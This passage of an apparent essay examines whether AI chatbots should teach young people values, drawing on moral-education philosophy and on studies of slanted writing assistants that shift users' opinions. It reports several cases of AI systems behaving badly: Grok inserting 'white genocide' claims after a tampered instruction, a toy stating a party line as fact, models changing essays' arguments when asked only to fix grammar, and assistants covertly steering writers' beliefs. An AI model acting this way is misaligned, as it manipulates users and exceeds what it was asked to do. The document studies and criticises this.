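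It is less clear that the therapists cause the change. Depression can make people harsher about themselves and others, so patients who recover may come to resemble healthy people in general, including their therapists. Suppose a patient starts at 2 on a seven-point scale of trust in authority, his therapist is at 5, and most people are at 4. If he returns to 4 because he feels better, he will seem to have adopted his therapist's values. A fairer test is whether patients end up closer to their own therapist than to other therapists. Welkowitz, Cohen and Ortmeyer found in 1967 that they were, though like-minded patients and therapists may have been paired from the start.

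The link with improvement is also questionable. T. A. Kelly's 1990 review found it mainly where therapists had judged who improved. Therapists may well see patients who have come to think as they do as getting better.

Defenders of restraint can accept that some drift happens. The counselling rule forbids a counsellor to impose values, and he can follow it even if a client picks up some of his outlook, just as a teacher can avoid preaching and still have pupils who imitate her. Defenders can also distinguish between the values that change. Jensen and Bergin's 1988 survey of American therapists found broad agreement that some values, such as taking responsibility for one's actions, belong to a mentally healthy life, but much less agreement about religion. Sex was among Rosenthal's topics, and a patient who adopts his therapist's view of premarital sex has got something he didn't ask for, whereas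 one who becomes more willing to take responsibility has arguably got what he came for.

Developers have one advantage over therapists. They can put the same question to a model ten thousand times in different wordings, measure which way it leans and retrain it. But they first have to decide what counts as neutral. OpenAI tells its models to give each significant view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. About half of Americans support the death penalty for murder, while every country in the European Union has abolished it, so an answer that seems balanced to a boy in Ohio might seem lopsided to one in Lyon. In either place, the most widely accepted view may not be the one with the best evidence.

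### The case for guidance

Supporters of guidance conclude that nobody can be neutral, and they cite the developers' own rules as proof. The first draft of OpenAI's rules, published in May 2024, included both an objective point of view and the encouragement of fairness and kindness among the default behaviours. The 2025 version instructs the model to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. In one of its examples, a user is thinking of dropping all her friends because they never understand her. The approved reply gently steers her back towards them by warning that dropping them might leave her more alone and asking whether she has told them how she feels.

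OpenAI protects this value more firmly than it protects balance. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the rule about supporting people's ties to the wider world, added in October 2025, is "root-level", so no developer or user can override it. Developers and users can change the default of objectivity. Askell and Carlsmith concede that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions.

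American schools tried something close to restraint in the 1960s and 1970s, called values clarification. Its founding text, *Values and Teaching* by Raths, Harmin and Simon (1966), asked teachers to help pupils discover and state their own values without judging them. The philosopher Christina Hoff Sommers, a critic of the method, told the story of a teacher whose eleven- and twelve-year-old pupils said they valued cheating and wanted to be free to do it on tests. The teacher answered that it was her class and that she personally valued honesty. Cheating is unfair to the pupils who don't cheat, which was a good reason to forbid it, but the method left her only her authority to appeal to.

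The British philosopher R. S. Peters pointed out in the 1960s that young children have to learn habits such as sharing and telling the truth before they can follow the arguments for them. A four-year-old with a talking toy is at that stage. A fifteen-year-old can mostly follow the arguments, so an adult has less excuse for telling her what to think without explaining why.

The main worry about teaching values is indoctrination. Philosophers have defined it by the teacher's methods or intentions, or by the kind of doctrine taught, but many now look at the state of the pupil's mind afterwards. A 2009 essay by Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena connects indoctrination with closed-mindedness. Two boys might both believe that bullying is wrong, but one can explain why and would listen if somebody argued that a particular joke wasn't bullying, while the other gets angry when questioned. Their belief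 is true, but only the second boy shows signs of indoctrination. So a teacher can indoctrinate children with truths, and can also teach a moral view firmly without indoctrinating anyone, if the pupils come to hold it for good reasons.

In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), the philosopher of education Michael Hand distinguishes directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a view is right or wrong, from non-directive teaching, which presents the arguments and lets pupils reach their own conclusions. He argues that teachers should teach a moral standard as justified when the justification for it is sound, and teach that the justification fails when it does. They should leave the question open only when informed and reasonable people can disagree about whether the justification works.

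Hand then argues that some standards have a sound justification. People are roughly equal in strength and vulnerability, they care more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers, and there isn't enough of everything to go round. Groups in that situation are always at risk of conflict and of failing to cooperate. Everyone therefore has good reason to accept, and to want others to accept, some basic rules: don't kill, hurt, steal, lie or cheat; treat people fairly, keep promises and help those in need. A teenager can follow this argument and check it against her own school. A teacher who relies on it is persuading her with reasons, so Hand thinks this isn't indoctrination.

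A familiar objection is that arguments of this type give a bully a reason to want everyone else to follow the rules, but not quite a reason to follow them himself when he can get away with breaking them. The list is also short and general. A teenager can learn from it that causing harm is wrong, but not whether a joke in a group chat counts as harm, and teenagers mostly ask about specific cases like that.

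### Three questions a teenager might ask

Whether bullying is wrong is the easiest of the three questions. Bullying hurts someone, usually someone weaker, and the rule against hurting people is on Hand's list. A chatbot that set out the case for and against would mislead users about how strong the arguments on each side are. OpenAI's rules also direct the model to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

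Whether the death penalty is just counts as an open question, because reasonable people disagree about whether anyone can deserve death and whether a state should have the power to kill its citizens. Parts of the question are more settled, though. Courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and a chatbot would mislead the boy if it called this one side's opinion. A good non-directive answer would state such facts firmly and leave the moral conclusion to him. This again resembles what OpenAI asks for on euthanasia.

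Hand's test is less help to the girl who asks whether she should cut off her father. He designed it for general standards that a teacher might put to a class, and she is asking about one man. What grown children owe difficult parents is contested, so that part of her question stays open. The chatbot also has only her account of him, written on a bad night, and moral philosophy can't supply his. Even a fully informed adviser might leave the choice to her, because she will have to live with it.

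The right response can depend on what she describes. If she writes that her father hits her, the chatbot should tell her plainly that this is wrong and isn't her fault, and help her reach an adult who can protect her. If she writes that he is strict about her phone, it would do better to ask what happened than to suggest that she think of him in terms like "toxic."

The two camps would therefore give much the same first answer to all three questions, but they differ over what comes next. Suppose a boy mentions that his friends post mocking pictures of a classmate and says it's only a joke. If he asked, a restrained chatbot would say that the pictures probably hurt the classmate, and would then return to whatever he wanted to discuss. A chatbot that practised directive teaching in Hand's sense, which aims at a result, would try to get the boy to see why the pictures are wrong, and might ask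 about them again the next day. A good teacher would do that, but Hand was writing about schools, and it is much harder to say whether a company's software should follow up with a child about right and wrong.

Harry Brighouse takes a middle position. In *School Choice and Social Justice* (2000), he argues that children differ in temperament, so their parents' way of life may not suit them, and that they are more likely to find one that does if they can compare alternatives and spot bad arguments. He argues that schools should teach those skills and introduce a range of religious and secular outlooks, without pressing children to use the skills against what their parents taught them. He calls this autonomy-facilitating education. In a support chat, the chatbot might show the girl how to imagine her friend's account of the quarrel and then let her decide what to make of it. This is still guidance,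 since some parents would rather their children didn't compare outlooks at all, but it commits the chatbot to far fewer conclusions.

### Who picks the values

Anyone who wants AI to teach values has to say who will choose them, and some products already express political positions. In December 2025, NBC News tested several AI toys, including Miiloo, which the Chinese company Miriat advertised for children aged three and up. When a tester asked whether Taiwan is a country, the toy said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China and called this an established fact. Asked why China's leader, Xi Jinping, looks like Winnie-the-Pooh, it called the remark inappropriate and disrespectful.

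Hand's test would rule out that answer because the status of Taiwan is deeply contested, which a three-year-old in Ohio wouldn't know. But the test only works if the people applying it are honest about which arguments are contested, and a government that calls the matter closed will want AI to treat it as closed. Chinese regulations require generative AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". We can't tell from the toy's replies whether Miriat chose the line or acquired it with a language model trained by another company.

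In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, tighten its reviews and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Users noticed the change quickly because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. If the instruction had applied only when somebody asked about South Africa, it might have lasted for months.

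Supporters of guidance can answer that neither case counts against teaching values as such. Somebody who can slip a political line into a chatbot's instructions can also do it to a supposedly neutral chatbot, and the developers who favor restraint have rules that leave room for this. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply to a user's question about the subject is a flat "No" followed by an argument. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Askell and Carlsmith also allow businesses that build on Claude to change its even-handed defaults, within limits. A homework app with a hidden party line could therefore comply with either company's rules on even-handedness, as long as it didn't break their rules on deception.

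OpenAI holds its own app to a stricter standard. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it promises never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Promises like this give people who favour restraint their best reply. If a company has said that its chatbot has no agenda, anyone who finds an instruction like Grok's can show that something has gone wrong. That is harder to show if the company has said that its chatbot teaches good values, because almost any political line can pass as one of the lessons.

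### Which questions count as settled, and who may decide

Different ways of sorting settled questions from open ones give different results. The simplest is to count a question as open if many people disagree about it, but this would make the shape of the earth an open question wherever enough people thought it was flat. Under Hand's test, a question is open if the disagreement is reasonable, and somebody has to judge that. A third approach is to treat questions as settled if their answers follow from the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights, and leave the rest to families. This suits a state school better than an app that people use in 150 countries.

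Suppose the boy who is afraid to tell his parents that he is gay asks a chatbot whether there is something wrong with him. The first method would treat this as an open question because enough people think there is, but a balanced survey of cultural perspectives would be a cruel reply. Hand argued in 2007 that schools should teach that homosexuality isn't wrong, because the arguments against it fail. Many religious parents would say that Hand has simply taken a side. OpenAI's rules seem to offer a way around the dispute, since they give a plain "Absolutely!" as an acceptable answer to a user who wants reassurance that it's all right to celebrate Independence Day. A chatbot could reassure the boy in the same spirit and still describe the religious debate evenly if he asked about it for an essay, though his parents might object to the reassurance.

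Parents and schools that object to the values an AI teaches would have trouble finding anyone to complain to. OpenAI doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But it also accepts that intelligence can't settle value trade-offs, so people have to. For now, its staff do this by drafting and approving the rules, with the help of public comments. At Anthropic, Askell, who wrote most of the company's rules, and Carlsmith aim for judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". Both companies publish their rules, which is more than most makers of toys and companion apps do, but parents and schools have no vote on them.

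Parents have the oldest claim to decide which values a chatbot teaches their child. They already choose their children's schools, churches and bedtime stories, and a chatbot that followed their values would at least be accountable to someone who knows the child. But Callan argues in *Creating Citizens* (1997) that parents may not raise a child to be "ethically servile", meaning so dominated by their ideals that she can't seriously question them. A similar limit could apply to a company whose chatbot a girl consults about everything, and Feinberg's argument for a child's right to an open future would support both limits.

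Schools have weaker ties to the child, but they answer to the public in ways that a software company doesn't. They teach from a published curriculum, and a parent who dislikes a lesson can complain to the teacher who gave it. Democratic governments can claim an electoral mandate, but governments of any kind also have the most to gain from shaping what young people believe. An American executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which leaves officials to judge what neutral means.

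If a mother learns that a chatbot has described her rule about going to church as controlling, she will want to know who decided that. It may have been the developer, the company that built the app, or nobody, if her daughter used the word first and the chatbot agreed. With most products today, the mother has no way to find out.

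## Whether writing with AI changes what writers believe

The boy with the death penalty essay never asked his writing assistant for an opinion, so rules about how a chatbot should answer moral questions don't obviously cover him. The sentence he accepted matters more if he sincerely argues against executions at dinner a week later than if he hands in the essay and forgets it.

### How an argument persuades the person who makes it

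Psychologists were studying whether arguing for a view changes people's beliefs long before language models existed. In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had male students give a short talk in favour of a view from an outline, while other students listened and followed the same outline. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the view than the listeners did. Janis and King suspected that improvising made the difference, so in 1956 they compared students who improvised a talk with students who read one aloud. The improvisers changed their minds more. Janis later attributed this to "biased scanning", in which someone who has to make a case searches memory for reasons on one side, and for a while those are the reasons that come to mind.

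Leon Festinger explained this differently in his theory of cognitive dissonance (1957). He argued that people feel uncomfortable when they notice that what they did clashes with what they think, and that they often relieve the discomfort by changing what they think. In his best-known experiment, students spent an hour on a very dull task and then told the next participant that it was fun, for either $1 or $20. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. On Festinger's account, $1 was too little to justify the lie, so those students half convinced themselves that they had meant it.

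Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that people's actions can change their attitudes without the discomfort of cognitive dissonance. People often learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they do. A man who is unsure whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he does because he is always eating it. Bem expected this self-perception to matter most when a person's inner sense of an attitude is weak, as it tends to be when an opinion is still forming. An experiment by Fazio, Zanna and Cooper in 1977 suggested that the two explanations apply to different cases. Dissonance seemed to explain why people changed their attitudes after arguing for a position they had found unacceptable, and self-perception why they changed after arguing for one they could already accept.

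The basic effect has held up better than dissonance theory's explanation of it. In 2024, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues reported a replication in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants. People who wrote an essay against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about a neutral topic. But whether they had felt free to refuse made no difference, contrary to dissonance theory.

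People in all of these experiments had to produce at least some of the argument themselves, but a writing assistant produces much of it for them. If Janis was right, that help should weaken the effect, because the boy searches his memory less. If Bem was right, the help may not matter much, as long as the boy sees the essay as his own.

### An assistant with a view on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that writing with a language model can change writers' views, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 American adults, aged 38 on average, to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to suggest a continuation in grey text about a second and a half after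 they stopped typing.

The assistant had a hidden slant. Each time the software requested text from GPT-3, it added an instruction to explain why social media is good or, for other writers, why it is bad. The model still tended to continue the argument of any writer who had clearly taken the other side, so the software repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With the instruction repeated, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side.

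A separate group of 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Unaided writers called social media bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains some of this, since the writers who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most towards their assistant's view. But those who took four to six minutes still shifted about half as much.

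Everyone then answered a survey. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. That is an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant had an effect of 0.19 in the opposite direction. Both are small by the usual convention. The effect on the posts was about 0.5, more than twice as large, so some writers presumably kept sentences they didn't quite believe.

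Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought beforehand, because stating a view first might have committed people to it. The recollections leaned towards the assistant's side by 0.14 standard deviations. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups started out so different, so some writers seem to have misremembered. Bem and a colleague reported the same thing in 1970, when students whose views had shifted after writing an essay believed they had always held the new view. If this happens to the boy, he won't notice that he has changed his mind.

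### Half a point on a five-point scale

The fullest evidence comes from two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). The team wrote down its predictions and analyses for both experiments in advance.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others had an AI assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion on testing in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics, to disguise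 its purpose.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, on a scale where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. Among 100 writers, that could mean that about 50 moved one step, for instance from "not sure" to a mild yes, or that about 25 moved two steps and the rest didn't move. The average would be the same in both cases, though a parent or teacher would probably care which it was.

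The list tested whether the assistant's effect came simply from telling people things they didn't know. It had a weaker effect than the suggestions did, so new information can't fully explain their influence. The comparison doesn't show what else contributed, however, because a list is easy to skim, while the suggestions arrived one at a time, in the middle of a sentence the writer wanted to finish.

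About 30% of the writers with an assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also shifted toward its view. This surprising result is hard to interpret because these writers chose to accept nothing, and they may have differed from the average unaided writer to begin with. But in the earlier experiment, writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that was also true here, those who accepted nothing started further from the assistant's view, and comparing them with unaided writers would understate how far they moved.

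In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and her colleagues supplied the missing baseline by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that it should be, because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not shift.

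Roughly three quarters of the assisted writers called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". That figure probably overstates how many missed the bias, because the question combined reasonableness with balance. A writer could rightly find the Eighth Amendment argument reasonable while seeing that it was one-sided. But most writers also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 30% of writers noticed an imbalance when the assistant opposed their view, but only 10% did when it agreed with them.

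The team told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less than those of people who got no warning, though the team had expected a warning to help.

### Judging ideas instead of having them

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 British and American adults immediately after they had written a post about social media with a slanted assistant. The interviewer showed each person a keystroke-by-keystroke replay of their session and paused it at each suggestion to ask what they had been thinking.

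People usually began with something of their own, such as friends they had made online during the pandemic. When they paused to plan a sentence, the AI suggested a complete one within a couple of seconds. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one of them said. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than thinking of something to say. If they more or less agreed, they kept it, and many then reworded it or added an example from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. Writers still draw on their own experience and voice, but they use them to develop a point the AI introduced.

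The boy's essay shows how this can unfold. It is invented, but most of its turns resemble something that an interviewee described.

A man writing with an AI assistant types "Capital punishment is". He has begun to think about a murder trial on the news, where the victim's mother asked for a death sentence. The assistant suggests "wrong because courts sometimes execute innocent people" in grey text. He had been wondering what he thought about capital punishment, and now he is wondering whether he agrees with the suggestion. He agrees, as almost anyone would, that executing innocent people is wrong, and he presses tab to accept the text.

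A writer stops to plan his next sentence, and the assistant suggests one saying that American courts have cleared about 200 people sentenced to death since 1973. He didn't know that and sees nothing wrong with it, so he includes it. One interviewee had meant to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted one suggestion after another criticizing it, because "they weren't wrong".

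The assistant next suggests that the death penalty doesn't deter murderers. He doubts this, deletes it and writes two sentences about how the death penalty would certainly deter him. The argument is entirely his own, but he is writing about deterrence because the assistant brought it up, and he has forgotten the mother at the trial. Two interviewees argued back in the same way.

The assistant's fourth suggestion is that poor defendants often get bad lawyers. He keeps it, cuts the word "furthermore" and adds a sentence about his cousin, whom a shop once wrongly accused of stealing. His sentence is now the liveliest in the essay, and it supports the assistant's point.

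By the fifth suggestion, the boy is pressing tab before he has read to the end, as two interviewees admitted doing. The suggestion is that the death penalty should be abolished, and he inserts "probably". If a teacher asked whether the assistant had influenced him, he would say no, because he rejected one suggestion and edited two more. One interviewee gave almost the same answer. The boy could have changed any word, but he could only judge the ideas that the assistant suggested, which did not include the mother's grief.

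This may be why warnings fail. If someone had told him that the assistant was biased against the death penalty, he would have checked the claim about innocent people more carefully, found that it was true and kept it. The warning wouldn't have supplied the missing arguments. A debriefing comes even later, after he has written about his own cousin in the essay. In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave students false feedback on a task and then told them it was false, but the students still rated their ability partly in line with it. They had probably thought of their own reasons why the feedback fitted, and the correction didn't remove those. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside each suggestion.

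Bhat and colleagues also looked for the same process in the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The logs explain that experiment's result in more detail but aren't a second test of it. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner. A suggestion was on their screens for about 110 of the 250 seconds they spent writing, and reading suggestions seems to have taken up much of the time they saved on typing.

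If writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their essay covered it were about four times as high. A topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays would then appear in about 50%. When the researchers counted only words the writers typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, or about 29% of essays in the same example.

Those figures partly reflect the writer's influence on the assistant, which continues whatever the writer has started, so someone already writing about addiction will see suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned the assistant's slant at random. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of what its users wrote, well above the topic's share in essays by people who wrote alone.

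### A changed essay and a changed mind

The boy's essay is now against the death penalty, but that doesn't prove he is. People sign birthday cards and form letters without believing every word.

Ordinary AI assistants change texts. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, none of which had a hidden slant, then wrote another version from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly by a few words. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

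Readers who didn't know which version they were reading then guessed what the writer was like. They judged the AI-assisted writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, out of 100. Their guesses also matched writers' descriptions of themselves less closely when they read the AI versions, so at least some of these texts represented their writers less accurately. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that did.

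Warnings made little difference here either. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to click past a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited the AI's paragraphs about as rarely as writers who saw no warning, and preferred them about as often.

Röttger and colleagues measured what readers inferred, but not what writers believed afterwards. Just over half of the writers who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than the one they had written. The AI's paragraph may have expressed something they already thought, or they may have come to believe it after reading it. Asking them to rate the proposal again at the end would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

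For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 American adults write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Essays by the heaviest users were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without AI. But these users chose to rely heavily on the chatbot, and people with no opinion about money might be more likely to do that. This result and the previous study's can also both be true, since an AI tends to hedge when it has nothing from the writer to work with, but may overstate the writer's position when it knows it. Heavy users said that the essays sounded less like them but were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone.

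The same team asked three language models to edit 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes changed the argument. One student had concluded that perhaps America isn't ready for self-driving cars. In the corrected version, the conclusion was that America isn't ready until it can introduce them efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". The students never saw these edits, and some might have objected to them.

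In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve posts on contested topics while keeping the writer's meaning, then used software to score how strongly each post supported or opposed its topic. The models tended to shift posts in similar directions, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. In the team's simulations, small shifts like these could grow as people read one another's posts, so AI edits could change readers' opinions even if the writer's own never changed. Röttger and colleagues found some support for the first step, the effect on readers, in that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further out of 100 than unassisted ones did.

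The evidence on whether writing with AI changes writers' own beliefs consists of surveys taken after the experiments with slanted assistants. Writers' attitudes did shift in those surveys, and the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues compared them with answers the same people had given weeks earlier.

### Writing about oneself

Assistants may change what people write about themselves, as well as about issues such as fracking. In an experiment by Poddar and colleagues (2023), 200 people introduced themselves to strangers with the help of an assistant that tended to suggest either interests, work or hospitality as a topic. The suggestions affected which of these topics they wrote about. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more Western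 in style, and the suggestions saved them less effort than they saved the Americans.

AI also changes how people tell their own stories. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when language models rewrite personal narratives, the stories contain less of what happened and more reflection on what it meant. Suppose a girl writes, "I quit the team because Maya stopped talking to me." A model might rewrite this to say that leaving the team taught her the value of independence. Telling the model to preserve the writer's voice undoes some of the change, but the rewritten stories still contain more reflection on the past and fewer explanations with words like "because".

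Many people now use AI to write about who they are. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a detector over nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, which forbids applicants to use AI. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that AI had probably mostly written. In the two previous years, a typical AI user was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to be admitted than a similar applicant who didn't use AI. Isley and colleagues also cite a survey of younger people applying to college, in which 30% had used AI for their personal essays and 6% had used it to produce a final draft.

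An AI-written application essay may describe someone quite unlike the applicant. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) describes software trained to predict applicants' backgrounds from their essays. About half of the real applicants had parents who went to college, but the software put 74% to 90% of the AI-written essays in that group, depending on which model wrote them. It also classified most of the AI-written essays as the work of private school students, although 85% of the real applicants went to public high schools. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, warn that such essays are converging on the stories that institutions favor.

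These studies examined texts, so they don't show whether applicants come to believe the stories they tell. Older research gives some reason to think they do. In experiments that Dianne Tice published in 1992, students who presented themselves to another person as outgoing, for example, later rated themselves as more outgoing than students who had given the same kind of answers anonymously. An admissions essay is among the most public things a seventeen-year-old writes, and she may go through ten drafts of it. But she also knows she is writing to get admitted, which might keep her from believing what she writes, just as someone can claim in a job interview to be passionate about the work without coming to believe it.

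### From slanted tools to ordinary ones

The researchers in these experiments wanted to know whether an assistant could change attitudes at all, so they built tools that argued for one side nearly all the time, unlike the assistant the boy has. These tools did change attitudes. An ordinary assistant leans less and not always the same way, so its effect on beliefs is probably smaller and could be close to nothing.

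Jakesch and colleagues had to add their second hidden instruction because GPT-3's text kept agreeing with writers who had taken a side. Without such an instruction, an assistant may instead mostly reinforce whatever the writer typed first, which would fit the finding that ordinary assistants make people sound more extreme. This might not change much for someone with a settled view. But the first thing the boy typed was half an accident, and an assistant that built on it could lead him to adopt it as his position.

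These experiments share other limits with the trials of chatbots and loneliness. The participants were adults paid to write one short piece online that nobody would mark. They gave their opinions in the same session, so we don't know whether the change lasted. Pupils might be easier to influence because more of their opinions are unsettled, or harder because they are used to arguing for whatever side the teacher gives them. Naaman and Jakesch also co-authored both experiments on attitudes and the interview study, so an independent team should repeat the work.

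A better test would take place in schools, with essays that teachers were going to set anyway. Several weeks in advance, pupils aged 14 to 17 would answer a questionnaire about twenty issues. Researchers would then randomly assign the pupils in each class to four groups. The first would write alone, the second would use an ordinary assistant that suggests text as they type, and the third would get the assistant only after finishing a first draft. Naaman told Science News that he works this way himself. If reactive writing explains the effect, the third group should shift less than the second, because they would have had their own ideas first. The fourth group would read the suggestions another pupil had received and then write alone, to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of co-writing. Someone other than the teacher would ask for the pupils' opinions again a week later and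 at the end of term. Adults could do the same tasks to show whether the effect differs by age.

An ordinary assistant has no single slant, so the researchers could first give it neutral openings to see which way it leaned on each topic, then predict that pupils would move that way. They could also test whether it reinforces the view in a pupil's first sentences, by checking whether assisted pupils ended up further towards the side they had started on than pupils who wrote alone.

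The test would have to be large. If an ordinary assistant had a quarter of the effect that Jakesch and colleagues found, or about 0.05 standard deviations, each group would need about 6,300 pupils for an 80% chance of detecting it. A good questionnaire beforehand could roughly halve that number by accounting for much of the variation between pupils. That would still mean about 13,000 pupils in all, though fewer would be enough if each wrote several essays under different conditions. But researchers wouldn't have to slant anything they showed children, since many of the pupils already use these tools for homework.

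If writing with AI changed pupils' essays but not their opinions, schools would have a problem with authorship and marking, but much less reason to worry about what pupils believe. If it changed their opinions too, and writing a first draft without AI prevented that, teachers could ask for the draft.

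## Whether confiding in AI changes how people see themselves and others

The girl who told a chatbot about her friend may have formed new beliefs about her friend and herself. Researchers have looked for both kinds of change, mostly in adults, and have much stronger evidence about how people judge others than about how they see themselves.

### Twenty traits before and after a chat

A conversation can change how people describe themselves even if nobody comments on them. In 1981, Fazio, Effrein and Falender asked students questions that invited either outgoing or shy answers. Students who had given outgoing answers later rated themselves as more outgoing and were more willing to talk to a stranger. A chatbot also asks questions, and users might pick up its manner.

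*AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people come to see themselves as more like the chatbot they talk to. In the study, 92 American adults, aged 39 on average, rated how well 20 traits (12 positive and 8 negative) described them, on a slider from 0 to 100%. They then chatted for 5 to 15 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o in its default personality. The researchers randomly gave half of them personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Afterwards, everyone rated themselves on the same traits again.

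To get ratings for the chatbot, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. They measured a person's distance from the AI by adding up the sizes of the gaps between their ratings on the 20 traits. Suppose there were only two traits, and a woman rated herself 60% friendly and 40% anxious, while the AI's averages were 90% and 10%. The distance would be 0.30 plus 0.30, or 0.60. If she rated herself 65% friendly and 38% anxious after the chat, it would be 0.25 plus 0.28, or 0.53. Her alignment with the AI is the first distance minus the second, or 0.07. The researchers calculated the distance between two users the same way.

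Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance from the AI fell from 4.19 to 3.83 out of a possible 20, or from about 21 to 19 points on a 100-point slider for each of the 20 traits. People who discussed impersonal topics moved a little under half as far, and that smaller shift could easily have been chance. Talking about oneself, rather than an impersonal topic, made a difference of about one point per trait.

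Longer conversations were weakly associated with more alignment. The correlation was 0.245, so the number of turns accounts for about 6% of the variation in how far people moved. People could stop whenever they liked after the first few minutes, so those who enjoyed the chat may have both stayed longer and warmed to the AI's style, without the extra time causing the change.

Users in the personal-topic group also became slightly more alike, with the average distance between two people falling by about 5%, from 5.32 to 5.07. Li and colleagues worry that if millions of people confide in the same model, their self-concepts could converge on its personality. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the statistical test treated the group's 1,035 pairs of people as independent. Each of the 46 people appears in 45 pairs, so a few who changed a lot could shift the whole average. The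 researchers also ran the test only on the personal-topic group, so a chat about an impersonal topic, such as cats, might have had a similar effect.

In that group, 72% said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves. This is unsurprising, since few people would notice a change of two points in a hundred.

### Towards the AI or towards a nicer self

All of these people talked to the same, probably likeable, personality. If GPT-4o rated itself high on positive traits and low on negative ones, anyone who came away feeling a bit better about themselves would have rated themselves more like it. Describing one's dreams to an attentive listener for ten minutes could make people feel better about themselves without any copying, while discussing the popularity of cats probably wouldn't, so this explanation also fits the difference between the groups.

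Li and colleagues checked whether the AI had simply told people what they were like. They searched all 1,919 turns for the 20 traits and found explicit mentions in only 13. But a chatbot can make someone feel clever or kind without using either word, for example by saying "What a wonderful plan."

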